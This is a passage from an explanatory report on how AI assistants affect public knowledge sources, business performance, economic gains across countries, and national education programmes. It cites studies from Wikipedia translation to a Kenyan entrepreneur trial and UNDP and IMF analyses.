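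Question-and-answer sites are more exposed. Programmers post far fewer questions on Stack Overflow than they did before ChatGPT, although activity there was already declining, so timing alone can't establish how much of the fall is due to AI. A Wikipedia article is still there for the next reader when someone uses ChatGPT instead, but when a programmer takes a new problem to ChatGPT rather than a public site, nobody else can find the question or the solution, and future models can't learn from it unless the company trains on private conversations. However, many of the missing questions may be ones that the site had already answered several times.

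### Translation and the largest Wikipedias

AI can also help people add to these sources. Zhu and Walker (2026), in *The AI Democratization Paradox*, studied machine translation, an earlier kind of AI than chatbots. In January 2019 Wikipedia added Google Translate to a tool that its volunteer editors use to translate articles. The tool produces a draft, and an editor corrects it before publishing.

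There was plenty to translate. Among the ten largest editions, 60 to 70 per cent or more of the most-read Spanish and Portuguese articles also existed in English in 2024, but only about 5 to 13 per cent of the most-read English articles existed in most of the others. (English has far more articles, so its "most-read" list is also much longer.)

By August 2020, Google Translate supported 90 of the 132 languages in the study, so Zhu and Walker could compare the change in those languages with the change in the other 42. By the last six months of 2020, the supported editions were each gaining about 119 more translated articles a month than they otherwise would have, a rise of 139 per cent on the earlier average of 85. Quality didn't fall. Editors deleted a smaller share of translations than before, and each new article attracted about as many readers as earlier ones. These figures count only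 articles made with the tool, so they include some that editors might otherwise have written from scratch.

The best-resourced tenth of editions gained three to four times as many articles as those in the middle and more than ten times as many as the smallest. They also gained more in proportion to their size, so the ratio between them and the other editions grew. In the earlier example of two learners, the ratio stayed the same because the tool multiplied both scores by the same amount. Sub-Saharan Africa saw little effect.

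Zhu and Walker link the unequal gains to what each community already had: active editors to check the drafts, existing articles to build on, and readers. The quality of Google's translation into a language made no clear difference. They describe these links as correlations, not proof of cause, but the findings suggest that a better model for Hausa or Lao may not be enough without people to check what it writes.

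Their "paradox" is that access spread while the sources became more concentrated. Translations reached a wider range of languages, but the share that came from English rose from 68 to 81 per cent. If the total grew by 139 per cent, the number of translations from all other languages would have grown by about 40 per cent, even though their share fell. Still, the accounts that people read and models train on in a small edition are increasingly likely to have been first written in English.

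The software made translation easier, but editors still chose which articles to translate. They translated biographies of women at twice the rate expected from random selection among existing articles, so their choices did not simply reproduce the gaps they found.

### How the findings fit the models of knowledge collapse

In the knowledge collapse model of Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, people who get good advice from AI put less effort into learning and so add less to what everyone knows. The Wikipedia study, which Acemoglu and Ozdaglar worked on with Lyu, comes closest to testing this idea, but it supports only the first step, since it found that people read some articles less. Reading doesn't add to shared knowledge unless some readers become editors, and the evidence that editing fell is weak.

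The basic model also assumes that AI advises only on particular cases, but Wikipedia's lost readers seem to have gone to ChatGPT for general knowledge. Programmers who no longer post their problems in public fit the model better, because posting used to make the solution to a particular case available to everyone.

Wikipedia's translators contributed more when they had a better tool, unlike the people in the model, who learn for their own benefit and add to shared knowledge only as a side effect. The volunteers set out to add to it. Translation software also makes it easier to pool what people know, which in the model always leaves them better off. But an article can be translated without anyone checking that it is still true, so if fewer people updated the English original, the translations would spread old information to more languages.

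Peterson's simulation, which uses "knowledge collapse" in a different sense, assumes that AI never returns ideas beyond a certain distance from the centre. The metaphors about time don't fit this assumption, because although rivers dominated, the same prompt occasionally produced pickpockets, glaciers and calligraphers. A more realistic simulation would make rare ideas less likely instead of excluding them. To decide how much less likely, Peterson would need to know how often people come up with such ideas unaided, which can't be measured using online recruits who hand in AI's answers as their own.

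## Economic studies and national programmes: who captures the benefit

A pupil who understands her vaccines better benefits even if her income never rises. Governments also want to know whether people who use AI assistants produce or earn more, and which people do. Few trials have measured incomes directly, and one of the most informative took place in Kenya.

### An AI adviser for small businesses in Kenya

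Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses through Facebook advertisements. About half, chosen at random, got a WhatsApp contact that passed their questions to GPT-4. The model's instructions described small Kenyan businesses, so that it would suggest borrowing from relatives or a savings group instead of looking for venture capital. Each answer gave three to five practical suggestions. The other owners got a standard business guide, and only one of the 640 mentioned the guide when describing changes to their business.

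On average, the assistant made no detectable difference to revenues and profits over the next two months. The estimated effect was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16, so a small average gain is possible but a large one is unlikely.

As planned in advance, Otis and colleagues compared owners whose businesses were doing better than the median before the trial with those whose businesses were doing worse. According to the final version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the assistant lowered the weaker half's performance by nearly 10 per cent and may have raised the stronger half's by over 15 per cent. The loss is more certain than the gain. In the 2024 version, the confidence interval for the loss was entirely below zero, while the interval for the gain ran from −0.02 to 0.38 SD.

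Suppose a strong business earns 40,000 shillings a month and a weak one earns 10,000. With these effects, they would earn 46,000 and 9,000, so the strong business would earn about five times as much as the weak one instead of four. The weak business would also be worse off than before, which didn't happen to the weaker learner in the earlier example, even with the least equal tool.

"Weak" here means weaker than the other participants. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had run the business for a year, so the trial provides little evidence about a market trader who left school at 12. Owners also reported their own revenues and profits. Two months may be too short to measure the effect of a price cut that attracts customers slowly.

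### Why the weaker businesses lost

Stronger and weaker business owners sent similar numbers of questions, on similar subjects, and got similar advice. Otis and colleagues trained a program to predict from an owner's questions which group the owner was in, and it did no better than chance.

Weaker and stronger owners acted on different suggestions. In the weaker half, about 51 per cent of owners with the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes, compared with 39 per cent of those without it. Stronger owners with the assistant described more specific changes. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* gives the examples of a cybercafe that began to rent out gaming accessories and a car wash that sold cold sodas to waiting customers.

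The researchers' explanation is that owners with better judgement benefit more from an open-ended adviser. The average owner received about 24 suggestions and had to work out which ones suited the business. A discount is easy to try, but it can be expensive. A shop that buys loaves for 50 shillings each and sells 100 of them at 60 makes a profit of 1,000 shillings. If it cuts the price to 55, it has to sell 200 loaves to make the same profit.

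This is plausible, but the trial randomly assigned access to the assistant, not how owners used it. Otis and colleagues call their analysis of the texts exploratory, and it can't establish that discounts caused the losses. Stronger businesses may also have had the cash to buy gaming accessories or a new detergent, while a discount requires no money up front. That would fit Mousa's argument that poor people often lack credit or customers more than they lack information.

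The result contrasts with studies in which AI helped weaker workers most. *Verified, not generated* (2026) offers a way to reconcile them. In the studies where AI narrowed gaps, it either passed on expertise that weaker users lacked or did a task it was reliably good at. For example, inexperienced online sales agents gained nearly six times as much as experienced ones. Where AI widened gaps or did harm, users had to decide for themselves what to accept. Some studies fit neither group, such as *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), whose field experiments in online retail found little statistical evidence that small and large sellers gained differently.

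On this account, factual questions are safer to ask an assistant than business questions, because the right answer to a factual question is the same for everyone. Whether to cut the price of bread depends on a business's costs, competitors and customers, and the assistant has this information only if the owner provides it.

AI may also affect starting a business differently from running one. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) found that after ChatGPT's release, areas that already had a lot of AI activity gained about eight more new small firms per quarter than would otherwise be expected. These areas probably differed from others in other ways too, and a new firm may never make a profit. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review, cites a study in which AI's effect on starting a business was especially strong among founders without management experience. If the Kenyan result holds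 elsewhere, AI may be drawing into business the people least able to judge its later advice.

Trials elsewhere should help settle this. Anderson et al. (2026), in *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, have registered a randomised trial of an AI mentor for entrepreneurs in Kampala. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Leveraging Voice-Based Digital Learning and Generative AI* describes a pilot with 1,200 business owners in Tanzania that includes a voice chatbot, which could reach people who read poorly.

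### An estimate of the time AI saves worldwide

Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), use Anthropic's records of Claude conversations to estimate the gains from AI across 86 countries. They value the time AI currently saves at $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 per cent of those countries' combined GDP. High-income countries account for 96 per cent of the total. The time saved is worth 4.2 per cent of GDP in those countries, roughly 0.6 per cent in middle-income countries and 0.1 per cent in low-income ones.

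For each kind of task, the calculation is:

value of time saved = number of conversations × hours saved per conversation × hourly wage

Changing existing software, for example, makes up about 4.3 per cent of Claude's conversations. Fan and Nguyen assume that people have 800 million conversations a week with all AI assistants, so about 34 million would involve this task. Claude estimates that the task takes a person 3.54 hours alone and 0.30 hours with AI, a saving of 3.24 hours. At an American programmer's wage of $50.89 an hour, the time saved would be worth $5.6 billion a week, or $293 billion a year. The main estimate instead uses each country's own wages.

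Only some of the numbers in this calculation are measurements.

| What goes into the estimate | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- |
| Each task's share of Claude conversations, by country | Measured, with software sorting the conversations |
| Wages | National statistics |
| Hours saved per conversation | Estimated by Claude |
| 200 million Claude conversations a week | Calculated from outside estimates of user numbers and an assumed three conversations a day for each active user |
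| Claude's 25% share of all conversations | Assumed, mainly from its share of the business market |

By changing the last two numbers, Fan and Nguyen get totals from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion.

The total also seems to count a good deal of unpaid time. Fan and Nguyen matched 93 per cent of the conversations in the February 2026 sample to an occupational task, yet Anthropic had classed only 46 per cent of conversations as work three months earlier. A conversation in which Claude helps a student with coursework counts as 2.52 hours saved, valued at an education worker's wage. Leaving out coursework and personal use might cut the total by about half. The estimate omits companies that connect their own software to Claude, and including them would raise the total.

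Saving time doesn't necessarily increase output. A programmer who finishes early may start another task or go home. Fan and Nguyen cite surveys in four rich countries in which most firms reported no measurable effect of AI on productivity or employment so far.

Their estimate more than doubled between August 2025 and February 2026, from $1.2 trillion to $2.7 trillion. Most of the rise comes from the assumed number of conversations, which they scaled for the whole market using visits to Claude's website. If Claude was growing faster than its competitors, their method overstates the rise.

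### Which workers save the time

Fan and Nguyen also ask whether the savings go mainly to well-paid occupations. Their concentration index is 0 if each occupation's savings are proportional to its number of workers, and approaches 1 if a tiny, best-paid group gets all the savings. It is 0.49 in the United States, 0.78 in Kenya, 0.84 in India and 0.98 in Tanzania. They conclude that the gains are spread relatively broadly in rich countries, but that nearly all the gains in many poor countries go to a small professional group.

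But American professionals make up 23 per cent of workers and get 84 per cent of the time saved, which is hardly broad. The index is much lower than Tanzania's largely because the United States has so many professionals. If they got all of the savings, the index would be:

index = 2 × (*R* − 0.5)

Here *R* is the middle professional's place in the national wage ranking, from 0 for the lowest-paid worker to 1 for the highest. In the United States *R* is about 0.77, so the index would still be only 0.53. In a country whose professionals were the best-paid 5 per cent of workers, *R* would be 0.975 and the index 0.95. The index correctly shows that AI's savings reach a smaller share of the workforce in Tanzania than in the United States, but it is poor evidence that American cleaners and drivers benefit much from AI.

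Two features of the data probably exaggerate the concentration in poor countries. To protect privacy, Anthropic hides tasks with very few conversations in a country, so only the most common tasks remain where few people use Claude. In 20 of the 81 countries with data from all three rounds, every remaining conversation fell into a single occupational group. The data also classify conversations by task rather than by the user's occupation, so a shopkeeper who has Claude write a small program is counted as a software developer, and a pupil who uses it for homework is counted under education workers.

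Concentration fell faster in countries where English is an official language. Fan and Nguyen suggest that models handle these countries' laws, syllabuses and business documents better because so much of the training text is in English. This explanation fits the tests of answers in other languages, but the difference is very small. The index fell by about 0.004 more every three months in these countries, and language and the other factors together explained only 14 per cent of the variation in how it changed.

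### The "Next Great Divergence"

In the nineteenth century, countries that industrialised became far richer than the rest, a split that historians call the Great Divergence. Over the past 50 years, many poorer countries have narrowed the gap. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) argues in its December 2025 report, *The Next Great Divergence*, that AI could reverse this trend. The report's principal author is Michael Muthukrishna, according to LSE's *New report from UNDP* (2025).

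*The Next Great Divergence* (Schellekens, 2025), a slide presentation by UNDP's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, bases its argument on two gaps. The capability gap is that countries with good connections, skills and institutions can use AI to raise productivity, while others can't yet. The vulnerability gap is that poorer countries have less money to retrain people who lose their jobs, and less ability to check the foreign systems they rely on.

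A country's mix of industries also affects how much it gains from AI. Schellekens estimates that AI raises productivity by 3 to 5 per cent in finance but by less than 1 per cent in agriculture, and poorer countries usually have a larger share of their workers on farms. So even if every bank and farm in the world adopted AI, richer countries would probably gain more.

The report and UNDP's summaries mix measurements with projections.

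| Statement | What kind it is |
| --- | --- |
| About a quarter of people in Asia and the Pacific are offline | Measurement, with gaps that statisticians fill by estimation |
| In South Asia, smartphone ownership is as much as 40% lower among women than among men | Measurement, from surveys |
| Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI has fallen by about 5% | Measurement from American data; AI may not be the only cause |
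| AI could add about 2 percentage points to the region's yearly economic growth | Projection |
| AI could add nearly $1 trillion to South-East Asian economies over ten years | Projection |
| AI may widen inequality between countries | Forecast, based on the argument about two gaps |

The projections depend on how many firms adopt AI and how much it helps them, and Schellekens acknowledges in his own slides that the size of the gains is hugely uncertain. UNDP's press release, *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), gives the growth figures without that warning, though it does say that gaps "can grow" unless governments act. Schellekens was more definite at a press briefing, saying that "AI is heralding a new era of rising inequality between countries", according to Khaleej Times' *AI could increase divide between rich and poor countries, UN report warns* (2025).

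The usage records are inconclusive because the ratio between rich and poor countries' AI use has hardly changed. The slides also discuss earlier technologies, distinguishing how long a technology takes to reach a country from how intensively people use it afterwards. A technology can reach every country and still widen the income gap between them if people in rich countries use it much more.

*The Next Great Divergence* (2026), a UNDP article on the report of the same name, discusses One Laptop per Child, which gave cheap laptops to pupils in poor countries. Pupils often left the laptops unused because schools lacked trained teachers, good local lessons and reliable connections. The comparison is useful for a ministry considering buying an AI assistant for every pupil.

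### Who owns the models and the computers

Even a country that benefits greatly from AI may depend on foreign companies for it. The United States has 53.7 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and China 31.9, together about 86 per cent of the world total, according to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), which describes a Microsoft report. That leaves about 14 gigawatts for all other countries combined. These figures cover all computing, not just AI. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a study that found cloud data centres with AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of which had the equipment to train models. Microsoft found in 2025 that the 200 best models all came from seven countries.

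A data centre inside the country doesn't remove the dependence. Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and others now sell governments "sovereign AI", which usually means running their technology on local computers under local rules. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveyed these products. According to Chang's (2026) summary of the findings, *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors*, the products often give a country more control over where its data are stored and which laws apply, but not over the underlying technology.

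A school system that relies on an online assistant can lose the whole service if the price rises, whereas it would keep any foreign textbooks it had already bought. Suppose a ministry pays $1 a month for each of 500,000 pupils, or $6 million a year, and the company raises the price to $3. The ministry would have to find $18 million a year or switch to another assistant, which would mean retraining teachers and checking the new assistant's answers in the local language. The company could also change its terms, for instance by raising the minimum age or using pupils' conversations to train its models.

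Access can also depend on politics. Anthropic doesn't operate in China, for example. Haefner (2026), in *AI’s biggest risk is becoming a geopolitical dependency*, warns companies that a foreign government could cut off the tools they rely on. Schools face the same risk. Li (2026) reports in *AI's new gatekeepers* that the American and Chinese governments increasingly want a say in who may use the most powerful models. A country that wanted an assistant only for schools could probably manage without those models, but a restriction on a company's whole service would still affect it.

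### Models a country can download

Some companies publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run the models. Many of the best-known open models are Chinese, including DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen. A ministry that has a copy can keep using it, much like a textbook, because the developer can't switch it off or raise its price.

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) describes DeepSeek's surging popularity in Africa, which it links to promotion and partnerships with companies such as Huawei. Microsoft counts people who visit DeepSeek's service, not people who run its model on their own computers. The people it counts depend on a Chinese company much as ChatGPT's users depend on an American one, though having both services available reduces the harm if one company leaves.

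A ministry that runs the model itself needs electricity, engineers and chips, which it almost certainly has to import. It also has to find or make a model that works well, and fast enough, in its pupils' languages. Its copy of the model won't improve by itself, so the ministry still depends on some company to publish better ones. But it can wait for them, because a pupil's question about vaccines doesn't require the latest model, and Microsoft estimated that the best Chinese models were less than six months behind the best American ones in 2025.

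Open models therefore protect a country well against a sudden loss of service, but much less against a slow decline in quality or a shortage of chips. Small countries could share the costs. UNDP's article proposes that South-East Asian governments build a common cloud for AI research and that South Asian governments jointly develop models in local languages. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle-sized power can match the United States or China on its own, but that such countries can keep a real choice if they act together. Countries that buy together would also be better placed to negotiate prices.

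The European Union prefers to limit foreign suppliers by law. Its Cloud and AI Development Act aims to keep non-European companies from running the computers for the most sensitive public work, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*. A wealthy bloc with its own cloud companies can do this, but a poor country that did the same might leave its schools without an AI assistant.

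### What OpenAI offers governments

OpenAI argues for adopting AI quickly. Osborne (2026), in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, warns that countries which use AI less fully than others "risk falling behind in ways that will be difficult to reverse". George Osborne, a former British finance minister, heads OpenAI for Countries, which makes agreements with governments. The warning resembles UNDP's, but OpenAI sells the technology it is urging countries to use, and it also stands to gain if a generation of pupils and teachers learns on ChatGPT.

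Governments have their own reasons to sign these agreements. Many pupils already use free assistants, and an agreement gives a ministry a private version, teacher training and some influence over the product. The first eight partners in OpenAI's Education for Countries programme were Estonia, Greece, Italy's association of university rectors, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, Kazakhstan, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. Singapore joined in May 2026. OpenAI says these programmes begin as research partnerships, but Estonia is the only country for which its progress report (OpenAI, 2026) names a study of learning.

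| Place | What OpenAI reported in May 2026 | What the figures measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estonia | ChatGPT Edu reaches over 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers | Access; a study of learning is under way |
| Jordan | Over 1 million students and 100,000 teachers have "engaged" with an assistant called Siraj | Use, perhaps only once |
| Kazakhstan | Over 84,000 educators completed training, and 9 in 10 of those surveyed find ChatGPT Edu useful | Training and opinion |
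| Slovakia | More than 9 in 10 university educators surveyed report higher productivity, saving about 5 hours a week | Opinion |

In Kazakhstan, 44,000 educators sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month, or about 34 each. This is decent evidence that teachers wanted to try the AI assistant, but use may not stay this high. In Sierra Leone, use was highest at the start.

Countries can also build or commission their own tools. The World Bank's *The AI skills divide in Europe and Central Asia* mentions a state-backed student assistant in Türkiye and BgGPT, a model for Bulgarian. It also says that SARO, a Romanian assistant for exam preparation, raised homework completion by 28 per cent. Higher completion isn't evidence of learning, since the Turkish pupils with an ordinary chatbot also did more practice and then did worse in the test.

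### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia's education ministry runs its programme through the AI Leap Foundation. Estonian students already had some of the best PISA results while using AI relatively little, so the programme is not a response to poor results. OpenAI describes the aims as adapting ChatGPT to Estonian schools, preparing teachers and building "sovereign capability". It is odd to expect sovereign capability from an American company's product, though Estonian teachers and engineers may learn skills they could use with another supplier.

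AI Leap, the University of Tartu, Stanford University and OpenAI are studying how AI affects the learning of more than 20,000 students, and OpenAI has promised to publish the findings. The choice of comparison group will matter more than the number of students. If all the students in a year group got ChatGPT Edu at once, researchers could compare them only with earlier year groups, or compare heavy users with light ones, who probably differ in other ways. They would learn much more if the schools that started first had been chosen at random. The students would also have to take some tests without AI, ideally including one a year or more later, because the trials so far provide almost no evidence about lasting effects.

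OpenAI has an interest in the result of the Estonian study, as Google did in Sierra Leone. The study would be more convincing if, as in Sierra Leone, the researchers registered their plan in advance and outsiders wrote and marked the tests.

### Cheap plans in India and limits in two American cities

In India, companies have marketed AI assistants directly to users. In August 2025, OpenAI began selling a cheaper plan there, ChatGPT Go, for 399 rupees a month, and in November it offered a free year to people who signed up. Reliance Jio, a mobile operator, offered eligible customers 18 free months of a paid Google plan. Free offers like these remove the price barrier for people who already have a phone and data. They also let companies win users in a huge market before charging them.

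The Indian offers could provide evidence about dependence on a supplier, although they were not designed to measure learning. The first one-year free subscriptions to ChatGPT Go ended in November 2026. If OpenAI published, by income and region, how many users then paid, returned to the basic free plan or left, researchers could see who had come to rely on the better version and who could afford to keep it.

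In September 2026, by contrast, New York City announced a ban on student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, as Education Week reported that month. New York's choice fits the dependence argument, because younger pupils are still learning the skills they will need to check an assistant's work. However, the trials don't show at what age a ban would stop being useful, and the one in Sierra Leone had too few younger classes to settle the question.

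A school ban also can't stop pupils from using an assistant at home. It may most affect those who have no computer or paid plan at home and would have used AI only in lessons, with a teacher present. Both districts could measure the effect of their bans by giving pupils the same supervised tests each year and comparing their progress with that of similar districts that still allow AI. They would also need to ask pupils what they use at home, because if pupils simply used chatbots for schoolwork at home instead of at school, the test scores would make it look as if AI made no difference.
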